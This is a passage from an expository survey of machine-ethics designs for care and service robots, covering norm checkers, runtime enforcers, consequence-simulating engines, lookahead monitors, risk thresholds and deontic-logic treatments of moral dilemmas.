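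The description leaves open whether the Action Manager checks a whole script before starting or each action just before performing it. This matters for tasks that are hard to abandon halfway. A robot that checks one action at a time might lift a patient out of bed and only then discover that it isn't allowed to enter the bathroom. Checking the whole script in advance avoids this, but the result may be out of date by the time the robot reaches the bathroom.

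### The bedside case, step by step

The procedure is easy to apply to Scheutz and Malle's story of the patient in pain, though they don't do so themselves. Suppose the patient's request starts a script with two actions, fetching the drug and giving it. The forbidden set contains "give medication" because the robot has no permission to give it.

| Step | What happens | What the trace now contains |
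|---|---|---|
| Receive the script | The robot has a goal, two actions and one prohibition | Goal: less pain. State: severe pain, no permission. Forbidden: giving medication |
| Check each action | Fetching the drug is allowed, giving it is not | A forbidden action in second place |
| Seek an alternative | The patient has already turned down a change of position. The planner proposes getting permission first, but every call fails | Both alternatives, where in the script they arose, and the failed calls |
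| Consult the ethical reasoner | The reasoner compares giving the drug without permission with leaving the patient in pain | The reasoner's recommendation |
| Override | The robot gives the drug | A forbidden action performed under an override, and the state that should result: the patient has the drug |
| Or fail | The robot withholds the drug | A failed script, with the patient still in pain |

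Because "give medication" stays in the forbidden set, the override covers only one dose. If the patient asks again four hours later, the robot has to repeat the whole procedure, and by then the supervisor may answer. The trace also shows that the robot broke a norm and when, which the robot will need if it has to justify its action. If the Action Manager deleted the prohibition, the record would look as though the drug had been permitted all along.

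One weakness the run reveals is that the Action Manager consults the reasoner only when it finds no permitted alternative, so even a very poor alternative prevents the consultation. For example, "Keep calling until somebody answers, then give the drug" is a permitted plan, but if the connection is down, the robot could keep calling all day while the patient suffers. Somebody has to decide how many calls are enough, or how much worse than the original plan an alternative may be.

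The procedure also treats the two duties in the story unequally. It starts from a forbidden action in a script, and failing to relieve pain is not an action in any script. If the patient were too ill to ask for the drug and no script for giving it started, the Action Manager would have nothing to check, and the robot could stand by the bed without registering a violation. Scheutz and Malle say that a morally aware planner should include every obligatory state among its goals. Such a planner would start a script to relieve the pain without being asked, but they list it as a requirement for future robots and had not added it to the Action Manager.

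### From forbidden actions to forbidden states

Scheutz and Malle describe another extension, in which a script can name a goal state instead of prescribing actions, and comes with a set of forbidden states. This is closer to how people give orders. A nurse can tell the robot to keep the patient hydrated, which in effect forbids the state of dehydration. To achieve the same by forbidding actions, the nurse would have to list everything that could leave the patient short of fluid, such as putting the glass out of reach or serving salty food without water. The nurse would almost certainly forget something, and a list of actions could not include omissions like never offering a drink.

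The robot pays for this convenience with a harder check. Looking for the goal state in the set of forbidden states isn't enough, because a goal can imply a forbidden state without being identical to it. Suppose the goal is "all medicines are in the locked cupboard" and the forbidden state is "the patient cannot reach the inhaler". The two descriptions have nothing in common. But an inhaler is a medicine, so reaching the goal puts the inhaler in the cupboard, and a patient who can't leave the bed can't reach it there. If $K$ stands for what the robot currently knows, $S$ for the goal state and $F$ for a forbidden state, the robot has to find out whether

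$$K, S \vdash F$$

holds for any $F$ in the set, where $\vdash$ means that the statement on the right can be derived from those on the left.

Looking up a state in a finite list always ends. A systematic search for a derivation ends if one exists, but may otherwise run forever. Suppose the robot's knowledge includes the rule that every dose is followed by a later dose. From today's dose it can derive tomorrow's, from tomorrow's the next, and so on. A forbidden state might follow from any of these new facts, so the program never runs out of facts to check.

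The robot therefore needs a limit on its search, such as a maximum time or number of steps, and a rule for what to do if it reaches that limit without an answer. If it goes ahead, it will miss any violation that takes a longer chain of reasoning to find, but if it refuses, it will turn down many harmless requests, because the search finds no violation when a goal is harmless. In 2014, Scheutz and Malle wrote that it was not clear how best to set the limit, though others had begun to propose solutions. A designer can guarantee an answer by using a simpler logic with a finite number of facts, but would then have to write a separate rule for every medicine instead of one rule for all of them.

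The check also applies only to states that the script specifies. A robot could keep a patient hydrated by waking them for a glass of water every hour of the night. The goal is unobjectionable, so the robot would have to forecast the effects of its plan to find the problem.

Scheutz and Malle called all this their "very first steps" and wrote that they had started to modify the Action Manager, but did not report finishing. The 2015 system by Scheutz and colleagues was also a first attempt. It is evidence that the mechanism existed, but not of how often it detected violations or whether people accepted the result.

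The Action Manager needs a forbidden set that suits the place, so the system has to recognise where the robot is. *Context-Sensitive Planning*, a later project, extends DIARC with a module for recognising places and a task planner that takes norms into account. The planner is meant to detect violations in a plan before the robot starts, so that the robot can refuse.

### Norms that arrive after the robot is built

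The Action Manager can replace or drop an action that a norm forbids, but some norms require an action that the robot's own program would never have chosen. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) presents a mechanism that handles both kinds of norm. Its example is a search-and-rescue robot that joins hastily assembled teams. One team may let the robot move rubble by itself, while another may require human supervision, so its designers can't build either rule in. Instead, they can put a general layer on top of the robot's existing decision program, and this layer applies whatever norms the team provides.

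One such norm is that a robot must tell the other searchers that it has surveyed a room before it goes to another one. In temporal logic this becomes

$$\Box\,\big(\text{in the room} \wedge \text{room surveyed} \;\rightarrow\; (\text{report} \;\text{before}\; \text{leave})\big)$$

where $\Box$ means "always". It might seem simpler to give the robot the goal of keeping the others informed, but then nothing would ensure that it reported in time. Adding a rule such as "if you have surveyed a room, report it" is no better, because the robot already has a rule that sends it on to the next room, and that one may well fire first.

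The layer instead translates the formula into small rules about the current step and the next, using a marker that means "waiting". Once the robot has surveyed the room, either it has just reported this or the marker is on. While the marker is on, the robot can't leave next, and its next action must either be the report or keep the marker on. It may still clear rubble while it waits. The layer also makes the report available as an action at every step while the marker is on, even if the decision program would never have proposed it.

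Translating a norm into a formula can slightly change its meaning. As written, the formula applies again at every step the robot spends in a surveyed room. A robot that reports the room and then clears some rubble must therefore report a second time before leaving. Repeating a radio message does no harm, but a formula built the same way for "give the evening dose before leaving the patient's room" could lead to a double dose.

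Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that every sequence of actions the layer produces complies with the norms, and that a robot without any norms behaves exactly as it did before. They call the first guarantee "weak compliance", and a robot could meet it without ever moving. If every possible next action would violate a norm, the layer allows none of them and the robot stops.

The layer handles only norms about actions, now or at the next step, so the designer of a bedside robot can't state the duty to relieve pain as a state to bring about eventually. The closest substitute might be "if the patient is in pain, the next action is giving the drug". If the robot lacks permission to give the drug, this rule and the ban on giving it without permission together rule out every next action, including another call to the supervisor. That could be worse than a failed script in the Action Manager, which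 would abandon only that script and could ask for an override. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave the choice of which norm to break to future work.

They do analyse how a robot gets into such a position. A lazy robot puts off the actions that norms require for as long as possible, and may leave them too late. If the rescue robot doesn't report the room until it is ready to leave, its radio may have stopped working. A greedy robot performs required actions at once, which can rule out other actions. If the team also forbids moving rubble in a room that someone has reported, the robot that reports early can't finish clearing a path. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues had not yet worked out when each strategy is safe.

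### Permission as a condition of the plan

The agent built by Olson and colleagues, which works out a person's current wishes from a series of statements, checks actions against norms at a different point. It plans with a hierarchical task network, a type of planner that breaks a task into an ordered list of smaller actions. Each way of breaking down a task has preconditions, facts that must hold before the planner may use it. Olson and colleagues add the precondition that the person concerned considers the act permissible, and the plan doesn't run if the agent can't prove this.

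When a user called Jan asks SocialBot what Karli likes, for example, the program has to establish four things before it answers:

1. It collects the facts of the present conversation, which serve as the context for any norms.
2. It identifies the request as a question from Jan about Karli's likes.
3. It looks for something that Karli has said she likes, and finds artificial intelligence.
4. It tries to prove that Karli would permit it to tell Jan this.

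If the program finds no preference at the third step, it replies "I don't know". If it fails at the fourth, it replies that it can't say, which tells Jan that Karli has stated a preference she doesn't want shared. This hardly matters for a taste in drinks, but refusing to answer a question such as "Is Karli taking any medication?" could reveal as much as answering it. SocialBot's check covers sharing a preference but not declining to share it.

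The program checks only once, before the plan starts. This is enough when the robot is saying a single sentence, because nobody has time to change their mind before it ends. A robot that takes ten minutes to collect someone's papers and carry them to a colleague would have to check again before handing them over, in case the owner had withdrawn permission in the meantime. Olson and colleagues' theory would cover this case if the robot's plan included the precondition at more than one point.

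This design has no override. If the supervisor did not respond, the bedside robot could not prove that it may give the drug, so under the prohibitive default it would withhold the drug and leave the patient suffering.

### Exceptions written in advance

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) have people write exceptions into the rules, so the robot does not need a trustworthy ethical reasoner to consult. Their rules have the form "if this condition holds, then do that, unless another condition holds, in which case do something else". A rule can have several "unless" clauses in a fixed order, with later clauses taking priority.

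Their robot looks after patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre, where it guides their exercises and reminds them of their diet. One of its nine rules applies during training. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule has three exceptions:

- If the patient has done fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are and what they would prefer.
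- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it tells them that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

A separate program, the enforcer, wraps around the robot's ordinary software and runs in a loop. It monitors the situation, determines which rules and exceptions apply, and changes the robot's behaviour if necessary. The enforcer reads the rules from a model as it runs, so staff can add or remove them without rebuilding the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real robot, and found that the robot followed the rules with negligible delay.

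The order of the exceptions is a moral decision that is open to dispute. De Sanctis and colleagues intend the robot to check for physical problems only after encouraging the patient, so that it doesn't suspend a session whenever someone feels lazy. The robot may therefore first tell a patient who stops because of a sore knee to keep going. For severe problems, De Sanctis and colleagues rely on the robot's main program, which is outside the rules.

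In this notation, an obligation can also have a deadline and a fallback, so a designer could use it to write the ten-minute rule that a critic might have suggested at the bedside. A person would then have resolved the dilemma in advance and could answer for the decision.

The four designs differ mainly in when they check and in what is left when no option keeps every norm:

| Design | When it checks | If no option is permitted | Evidence |
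|---|---|---|---|
| Action Manager | Each action and goal state in a script | The ethical reasoner may recommend an override; otherwise the script fails | An early implementation in DIARC |
| van Riemsdijk and colleagues | Every step | The agent stops | Mathematical proofs |
| Olson and colleagues | Once, before the plan | The plan does not run | Proofs and 1,536 artificial dialogues |
| De Sanctis and colleagues | Repeatedly, in a loop | An exception settles the case if someone has written one | Simulation and a real robot |

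### What the checks miss

These checks miss violations of norms that the robot hasn't been given. The Action Manager permits any action that isn't in its forbidden set, and van Riemsdijk and colleagues' layer permits any action that no norm rules out. If nobody has told the robot that it may not read a patient's letters, both will let it do so. Prohibiting actions by default would catch this case, but a household robot can't do that for every act. Missing facts also let violations through. The robot that locks away the medicines will pass the test for forbidden states if its knowledge base doesn't list an inhaler as a medicine.

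The robot can also be wrong about the state it is in. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the agent's information matches the world, so their proof guarantees compliance only in the world as the robot represents it. The Action Manager has a related problem because it infers states from the pre- and postconditions of actions. After the robot gives the patient a tablet, the Action Manager infers that the patient has taken it. If the tablet has rolled under the bed, the trace will contain a false statement unless another component detects the error. The robot may then refuse to give a second dose because it classes it as dangerous, and later cite the trace to justify the refusal.

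Errors can also come from how designers describe actions. "Clear the table" sounds harmless, even when it includes throwing away a mug that belongs to Casey. The Action Manager's recursive check would find the problem if the script broke the task down as far as "throw away this mug" and the robot had information about who owned it, but the check can't examine steps more detailed than those in the script. Scheutz and Malle therefore ask for richer descriptions that separate an action's means, end and side effects, partly because people judge deliberate harm differently from harm that is an unavoidable by-product of a legitimate act. They add that these descriptions must be compact enough for the robot's components to exchange. It isn't obvious that one description can be both rich enough and compact enough.

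The problem is greater for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Such a model might receive "clear the table" and produce a continuous stream of motor commands with no named steps. A norm checker could approve or reject the instruction, but it would have no list of smaller actions to check.

### People who change the situation

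A check is valid only while the situation stays the same, even if the check is correct and uses an accurate state and a detailed description. People who share a task with a robot keep changing the situation. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how robots cope with this in 13 simulated tasks, in which a person plays one of three roles. An instructor shows the robot what to do by gestures or demonstration. A collaborator works with the robot, for example by taking an object from its gripper. An intruder disrupts the robot's work, and the robot has to stay safe and then recover the task.

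Liu and colleagues trained three models on these tasks: GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, both vision-language-action models, and ACT, a simpler model that imitates demonstrations. They then tested them on ten new runs per task, in which the person's timing and movements and the starting scene varied. GR00T N1.5 had the best success rate in every role, though it shared that place with π0.5 for instructors and with both other models for intruders. All its scores in the table run from 0 to 1:

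| Role of the person | Success rate | Steps in the required order | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 0.533 | 0.667 | 0.993 |
| Collaborator | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Intruder | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.735 |

With an intruder present, all three models succeeded in only one run out of ten. They often continued with the original plan as if nobody had intervened, and as a result came too close to the person or left the task in a state from which they did not recover. The published rates are consistent with three instructor tasks, seven collaborator tasks and three intruder tasks, so the intruder rate probably represents three successes in thirty runs. That is too few runs to rank the models, but enough to show that they all handled intruders poorly.

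Temporal logic handles norms about order well, such as "report before leaving" and "permission before medication". But a checker that tested only the order of steps would have missed the failures in the intruder tasks. The robots scored perfectly for order in those tasks and still failed nine times out of ten, because they went on to the next step when it no longer made sense.

The benchmark provides limited evidence about moral norms. Its people are simulated, its safety scores mostly concern collisions and distance, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a test of real-world safety. None of the models had a norm checker, so the results show what problems a checker would face, not how well it would handle them. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may respond better. Training in simulation can help. On a small physical arm, GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts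 after training on 20 real demonstrations per task, and in 13 of 30 when it had first trained on simulated runs. On the task with an interfering person, its successes rose from 0 to 4 out of 10.

The label "intruder" also implies that the interference is invalid, which a robot in a home could not assume. The benchmark rewards a robot for resisting invalid interference and returning to its task. But a person who takes a mug off the robot's tray may be the mug's owner, in which case the robot should let go and drop that part of the job. The movement looks the same whether or not the person owns the mug. To respond correctly, the robot has to treat the intervention as possible evidence about a norm and not merely as an obstacle, much as Baxter did when Xuan called out that the object was hers.

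A checker could repeat its test several times a second and interrupt the model whenever the answer changed. De Sanctis and colleagues' results suggest that the computation need not be slow, at least for a small set of rules. Deciding what the robot should do when interrupted is harder, because stopping is also an action. A robot that freezes while helping a person carry a table downstairs leaves the person holding the weight, so the checker would need to have a permitted way of stopping ready before the robot picks up its end.

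## Predicting violations by simulation and probability

A robot can break a norm without taking any action that a checker would reject. Suppose a robot is carrying towels along a hospital corridor while a patient with poor eyesight walks towards an open floor hatch. A checker would allow the robot to keep moving or to stop, but the patient falls either way. To anticipate this, the robot has to estimate where the patient will be in a few seconds and how each of its own actions would change that.

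### The consequence engine

A robot can make such estimates with a simulator of itself and its surroundings. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, call theirs a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and works as follows:

1. A tracking system gives the engine the current positions and headings of the robot and the person.
2. The engine simulates one of the robot's possible next actions together with the person's likely movement.
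3. It rates the danger of the outcome, separately for the robot and the person. In their example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a hole.
4. It repeats the simulation and the rating for every other action.
5. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine passes on the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it passes on only the actions that are least dangerous for the person.
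6. The controller chooses among the actions that remain, for example the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

In the example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
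| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls |

A robot that considered only its own safety would go left or stand still. Because one action is less dangerous for the person than the others, the engine forwards only that action, and the robot deliberately causes a minor collision to prevent a fall. The collision breaks the usual rule against bumping into people, so the engine is also using the ratings to determine which of two foreseen violations is worse.

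Winfield explains on Robohub, a robotics news site, that the engine only rules out bad actions and doesn't control the robot. "Bad" can mean unsafe, unethical or not allowed. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield adds that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, whereas an ethics based on duties is much harder to build. Many moral norms concern duties. For example, entering a bedroom without permission wrongs the person who sleeps there even if nothing bad follows. A simulator can still help with such a norm if the designer counts "the robot is in the bedroom without permission" as a bad outcome, because it can predict where the robot will end up. It would be much less help in predicting whether a remark will humiliate a patient.

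### One person in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck had the engine, and another stood in for the person. The stand-in drove straight ahead and couldn't detect the virtual hole, a square 60 centimetres across. But it did swerve around obstacles, so the robot with the engine could save it by getting in its way.

The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, and the engine started a new round every half second. Each round could therefore cover 300 simulated seconds, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 actions. Looking 20 seconds ahead on the same laptop would have left time for only 15 actions.

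When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot intercepted it in every run and then continued to its own goal. The researchers added a second stand-in, and both headed for the hole from the same distance. The robot rescued at least one of them in about 58 percent of 33 runs, including 9 percent in which it rescued both. It rescued neither in the remaining 42 percent.

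The robot failed because it hesitated. In the run that Winfield and colleagues describe in detail, the engine gave neither stand-in priority, so the robot tried to reach both and was too late for either. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, calls this "dithering". The robot then turned back towards its own goal, as the rule requires. Once it can no longer help, all its actions are equally bad for the others, so the engine allows any that are safe for the robot.

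The successful runs depended on chance. Small differences in starting time and position sometimes led the engine to detect one danger before the other, so the robot was already on its way when the engine detected the second. In the run that failed, the robot had predicted both falls, so better prediction would not have helped. It needed a reason to stick with one rescue, even an arbitrary reason such as a small bonus for continuing the rescue it had started.

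Prediction was fairly easy in these trials because the stand-ins followed a simple program that the engine could simulate, an overhead tracking system supplied their positions, and the researchers had programmed the hole into the simulator in advance. A real person might notice the robot and step round it, or speed up to get past. Winfield and colleagues present the work as a proof of principle and don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

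### Later versions of the engine

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the design to small humanoid NAO robots. Their robot uses the other robot's gaze direction to infer which of two places that robot is heading for. Their robot then simulates at most five destinations for itself: the two places and three points along the other robot's predicted path. It drops any that it couldn't reach in time.

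In four experiments, the robot avoided a dangerous place, went there when ordered to, blocked a stand-in that was heading there, and postponed an order until it had made such a rescue. It changed course only if the best option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which stopped it from switching back and forth over trivial differences. But the experiments had only one stand-in, so they don't show whether this margin prevents the hesitation. The margin could even make matters worse, because with two people in equal danger, neither rescue would score 0.2 higher than the other, and the robot might stay on its original course.

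A robot that predicts a mistake can sometimes warn the person instead of blocking them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), the robot extrapolates a person's movement to predict which button they are about to press, and waves its arms if it is the wrong one. If the robot predicts incorrectly, waving does much less harm than colliding with the person.

These robots choose from a limited set of options, so they can't prevent a violation if none of the options would. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues add a planner that generates new plans when doing nothing could break an ethical rule, and a recorder that logs the reasoning. They also formally verify the part that makes decisions, though this proof, too, depends on the quality of the robot's information.

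A robot can also lose the chance to help before it detects any danger. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment with two people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, each person had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers used a model checker, which examines every course of events the model allows, to prove that a person never falls if the robot has a safe path to that person whenever it believes the person is in danger. They then used a probabilistic model checker to calculate each person's probability of falling, which was 0 for one and about 0.72 for the other.

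The difference came from the robot's first move. The robot couldn't tell that anyone was in danger until somebody had moved, and by then it had gone to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. This could leave the hole between the robot and the second person. Moving there hurt nobody and broke no norm, but it could make a later rescue impossible.

### How far ahead a monitor must look

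In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study how far a monitor must look ahead to avoid such traps. Their monitor uses a guard, a function that determines after each step which states the system may enter next. Ideally, a guard prevents every violation, allows all harmless behaviour, and never leaves the system without a permitted next state. The lookahead window is the number of future steps the guard can examine.

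Here is a small invented example. A robot pushing a heavy laundry cart reaches a junction and can take either a ramp or a level corridor. The ramp leads into a treatment room, which the robot must not enter during an examination, and the robot can't stop or reverse the cart on the slope. The two routes are:

- junction → ramp → treatment room (forbidden)
- junction → corridor → laundry (permitted)

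With a window of one step, the guard checks only the ramp and the corridor. Being on the ramp breaks no norm, so the guard permits it. One step later, the only possible next state is the treatment room, and the cart will roll into it even if the guard forbids that state. With a window of two steps, the guard follows both routes to the end and blocks the ramp while the robot can still choose the corridor.

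If the ramp took two steps to descend, the guard would need a window of three. Alechina and colleagues give a similar example, in which a window of three works but a window of two leaves the system with no permitted next state. The guard has to act at the last state from which the violation can still be avoided, which may come long before the violation itself. They also show that for some norms the window has to be as long as the longest route through the model that never visits the same state twice. A consequence engine that simulates only 10 seconds ahead has the same weakness. If the cart takes 15 seconds to roll down the ramp, the engine will rate the ramp as safe.

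For a norm that forbids certain states, the designer can avoid the long window by computing in advance a list of states in which a violation has occurred or can no longer be avoided. The list starts with the forbidden states. A program then adds every state from which all next steps lead to a state already on the list, and repeats this until it finds nothing more to add. In the example, it starts with the treatment room and adds the ramp, but it doesn't add the junction because the robot can still take the corridor from there. The robot then needs to look only one step ahead and avoid the listed states.

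This works only if the designer has a complete model of what can happen, and the list changes whenever the norm or the building does. If an examination starts while the cart is halfway down the ramp, neither the list nor a longer window will help unless the model allowed for an examination starting.

A robot can always put off an obligation that has no deadline, such as the duty to relieve pain eventually, for one more step. Alechina and colleagues prove that, in general, no guard can enforce such a norm while allowing every acceptable delay. A guard can still enforce it by being stricter than necessary, for example by making the robot act at once.

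Guards also work less well with people, because a robot can't block a person's steps. In the formal model, the guard can block any agent's steps, and it permits a step as long as at least one continuation keeps the norm. If the only acceptable continuation depends on a person staying out of a room, the robot has to estimate how likely that is.

### Probability and the threshold for acting

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, simulate a robot vacuum cleaner that finds broken glass in one room while a person is in the next. At each step, the person changes rooms with probability 0.125. The chance that the person stays out of the hazardous room for one step is therefore 0.875, and the chance of staying out for $n$ steps in a row is $0.875^n$. The probability that the person enters within $n$ steps is

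$$P(n) = 1 - 0.875^n$$

For five steps, this gives $1 - 0.513$, or about 49 percent. For two steps it gives about 23 percent, and for ten, about 74 percent.

The calculation assumes that the probability is the same at every step, whatever the person is doing. In another of Kasenberg and Scheutz's scenarios, the person doesn't change rooms while talking on the phone, so the risk is zero until the call ends. Someone already walking towards the door will probably arrive much sooner than the formula predicts.

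A robot could use such a forecast by interrupting its work whenever the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Whether it intervenes also depends on the horizon, or how many steps ahead it looks. Suppose the threshold is 30 percent and the robot looks one step ahead. It calculates a risk of 12.5 percent at every step, so it never intervenes, however long the glass lies there. If it looks five steps ahead, it calculates a risk of 49 percent and intervenes immediately.

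The horizon should therefore cover the whole time the glass would stay on the floor if the robot carried on with its work. If the robot needs two steps to clear the glass, the person has a 23 percent chance of walking in before it finishes, even if it starts at once.

An example with 300 invented situations can illustrate how changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. The robot's forecasts are accurate, and the risk that the person will walk in is 10 percent in 100 situations, 49 percent in another 100 and 90 percent in the rest. If the robot did nothing, the person would walk in 149 times. In this example, every intervention succeeds, and a false alarm is an intervention when the person would have stayed out anyway.

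| Threshold | Interventions | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | 151 | 0 |
| 30% | 200 | 61 | 10 |
| 70% | 100 | 10 | 59 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 30 percent prevents 49 more violations but causes 51 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. Let $c$ be the cost of an intervention, $h$ the cost of a violation and $p$ the predicted risk. Waiting has an expected cost of $p \times h$, so the robot should intervene when

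$$p > \frac{c}{h}$$

If stepping on glass is 20 times as bad as an interruption, the threshold is 5 percent. For a discourtesy that is twice as bad, it is 50 percent. A robot with one threshold for all norms would either interrupt too often over discourtesies or act too late to prevent injuries. Choosing the ratio is a moral judgement, much like choosing the size of a penalty in a reward function. The formula also leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms. People who hear a warning every few minutes will probably start to ignore it.

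All of this requires accurate forecasts. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the robot knows every probability in its model, and acknowledge that this is rarely true in practice. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) converts a well-studied model of human behaviour into a Markov decision process for a particular setting. A probabilistic model checker then predicts what the person will do and computes a policy for the robot. The decision process leaves part of the person's behaviour unspecified, which seems wiser than inventing precise probabilities for it. In the 2021 talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis still listed sequences of actions among the open questions for ethical robots, and asked how reasoning about risk and uncertainty would fit in.

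### Checking what a person takes for granted

Sometimes the cause of a violation already exists when a person gives an instruction, but the person doesn't know about it. Someone might tell a robot, "Enter the room and talk to them", unaware that a "Do Not Disturb" sign is hanging on the door. To prevent this violation, the robot has to identify the assumptions behind the instruction and check whether they are true, but it doesn't have to forecast anyone's movements.

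Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, present a system that does this with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, and information from the robot's own sensors and connected devices. "WSM" stands for world-state mismatch, a condition that the instruction presupposes but the robot can't verify. For the room with the sign, the procedure would run roughly like this:

1. The language model lists what the instruction assumes, such as that the people inside are willing to receive a visitor. It also proposes what kind of mismatch there might be and what evidence would settle the matter.
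2. The system collects that evidence, for example from the sign, the door lock and a calendar.
3. The language model revises its proposal in the light of the evidence, and the system discards any mismatch that the evidence doesn't support.
4. If several mismatches remain, safety comes first, then norms, then conflicts between users, then efficiency. The robot then asks for permission, refuses or suggests an alternative before it does anything irreversible.

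The system raises an alert if the request fails a safety and norm check, or if a weighted score for the mismatches exceeds a threshold. This score is not a probability, so a threshold of 0.3 wouldn't mean a 30 percent risk. Zhang and colleagues leave calibrating the threshold to future work.

They tested the system on ten everyday cases, with five physical trials each. In a separate test without a robot, they gave the language model written descriptions of six of the cases, with and without the facts from connected devices. They also describe two household scenes that only illustrate what the system might do:

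| Case | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Do Not Disturb" room | Physical trials | Expected response in 5 of 5 |
| All ten cases | Physical trials | Expected response in 44 of 50 |
| "Do Not Disturb" room | Written descriptions | Mismatch identified in 10 of 10 with the device facts, 0 of 10 without |
| All six cases | Written descriptions | Mismatch identified in 58 of 60 with the device facts, 10 of 60 without |
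| Opening a window, hanging out laundry | Illustration | Not tested |

The drop from 10 to 0 shows that the language model needed the evidence, which is unsurprising because the description otherwise contained no sign, locked door or calendar entry. The result doesn't show that a robot would collect the evidence reliably, since the researchers supplied the device signals as text. In the physical trials, the system did worst on disagreements, such as one between a parent and a child over the television or one between a doctor and a patient over whether to continue treatment. It gave the expected response in three of five trials of each.

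Three human judges also labelled the 50 trials. The system agreed with them in 86 percent of trials about whether to intervene before the first irreversible action. A comparison system agreed in 10 percent, but it could hardly do better because it reacted only after something had gone wrong. A fairer comparison is the original system without the evidence from connected devices, which agreed in 72 percent.

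The trials give little idea of how often the system would raise a false alarm. Nearly all the cases were designed around a mismatch, so even a system that objected to most requests would rarely have been wrong. A home robot would mostly receive harmless requests, and even a small rate of needless questions could become tiresome.

The system comes closest to forecasting in the laundry example, where a user asks the robot to hang clothes on the balcony and the robot checks whether rain is likely later. The tested cases mostly concern existing facts that the user has overlooked, such as a light that is already off. They are therefore much better evidence that the system can detect existing mismatches early than that it can predict future ones.

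More sensors would reveal more of these facts, but someone has to decide where to put them. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, Criado criticises the common assumption that monitors can observe everything at no cost, and proposes a monitor that selects which resources to deploy. In a home, monitoring also reduces privacy, because the robot may have to read someone's calendar and check whether their door is locked to learn that they don't want to be disturbed.

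The evidence can also be out of date. A guest may have gone out and left the sign on the door, so the robot's question is merely unnecessary. But if a patient has missed a meal and isn't answering the phone, a robot that respects the sign could leave them injured on the floor.

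## Choosing when every option breaks a norm

Suppose the robot knocks at that door and nobody answers. It can enter despite the sign, or stay out and perhaps leave an injured patient on the floor. The bedside robot with the broken connection faces a similar choice, but it already has the relevant facts, so better prediction would not help it.

### The dilemma in logic

Scheutz and Malle put the bedside case into deontic logic. Write $g$ for giving the drug, $p$ for having the supervisor's permission and $s$ for the patient being in pain, and let $\Diamond$ mean "it is physically possible that". The dilemma then takes seven lines:

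1. $\neg p \rightarrow O(\neg g)$: without permission, the robot must not give the drug.
2. $s \rightarrow O(g)$: if the patient is in pain, the robot must give the drug.
3. $\neg p$: the robot has no permission.
4. $s$: the patient is in pain.
5. $O(\neg g)$, from lines 1 and 3.
6. $O(g)$, from lines 2 and 4.
7. $\neg\Diamond(g \wedge \neg g)$: the robot can't both give the drug and not give it.

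These lines are consistent and describe a robot that has two duties but can fulfil only one. A contradiction arises when we add the principle, usually credited to Kant, that "ought implies can", or $O(A) \rightarrow \Diamond A$. Standard deontic logic also has a rule called agglomeration, which combines a duty to do A and a duty to do B into a duty to do both. Lines 5 and 6 give $O(g \wedge \neg g)$ by agglomeration. "Ought implies can" then gives $\Diamond(g \wedge \neg g)$, which line 7 denies.

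In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way could derive a duty to do anything, including tipping the patient out of bed. Kasenberg and Scheutz point out that under some basic deontic principles, a single conflict between norms makes everything obligatory, even without Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".

The philosopher Bernard Williams avoided the contradiction by giving up agglomeration, the rule that two duties combine into a duty to do both. Both duties then hold, but they do not form one impossible duty. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, considers this too crude and makes the rule conditional on "ought implies can". That seems better for a robot, which should still be able to infer that it must both call the supervisor and log the call if it has a duty to do each. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A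 Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, avoid the problem by restricting the language so that a duty can apply only to a single simple statement. This rules out the formula $O(g \wedge \neg g)$ and allows an act to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

These repairs keep the robot's reasoning sane, but they don't tell it what to do.

### Whether inability lifts the ban

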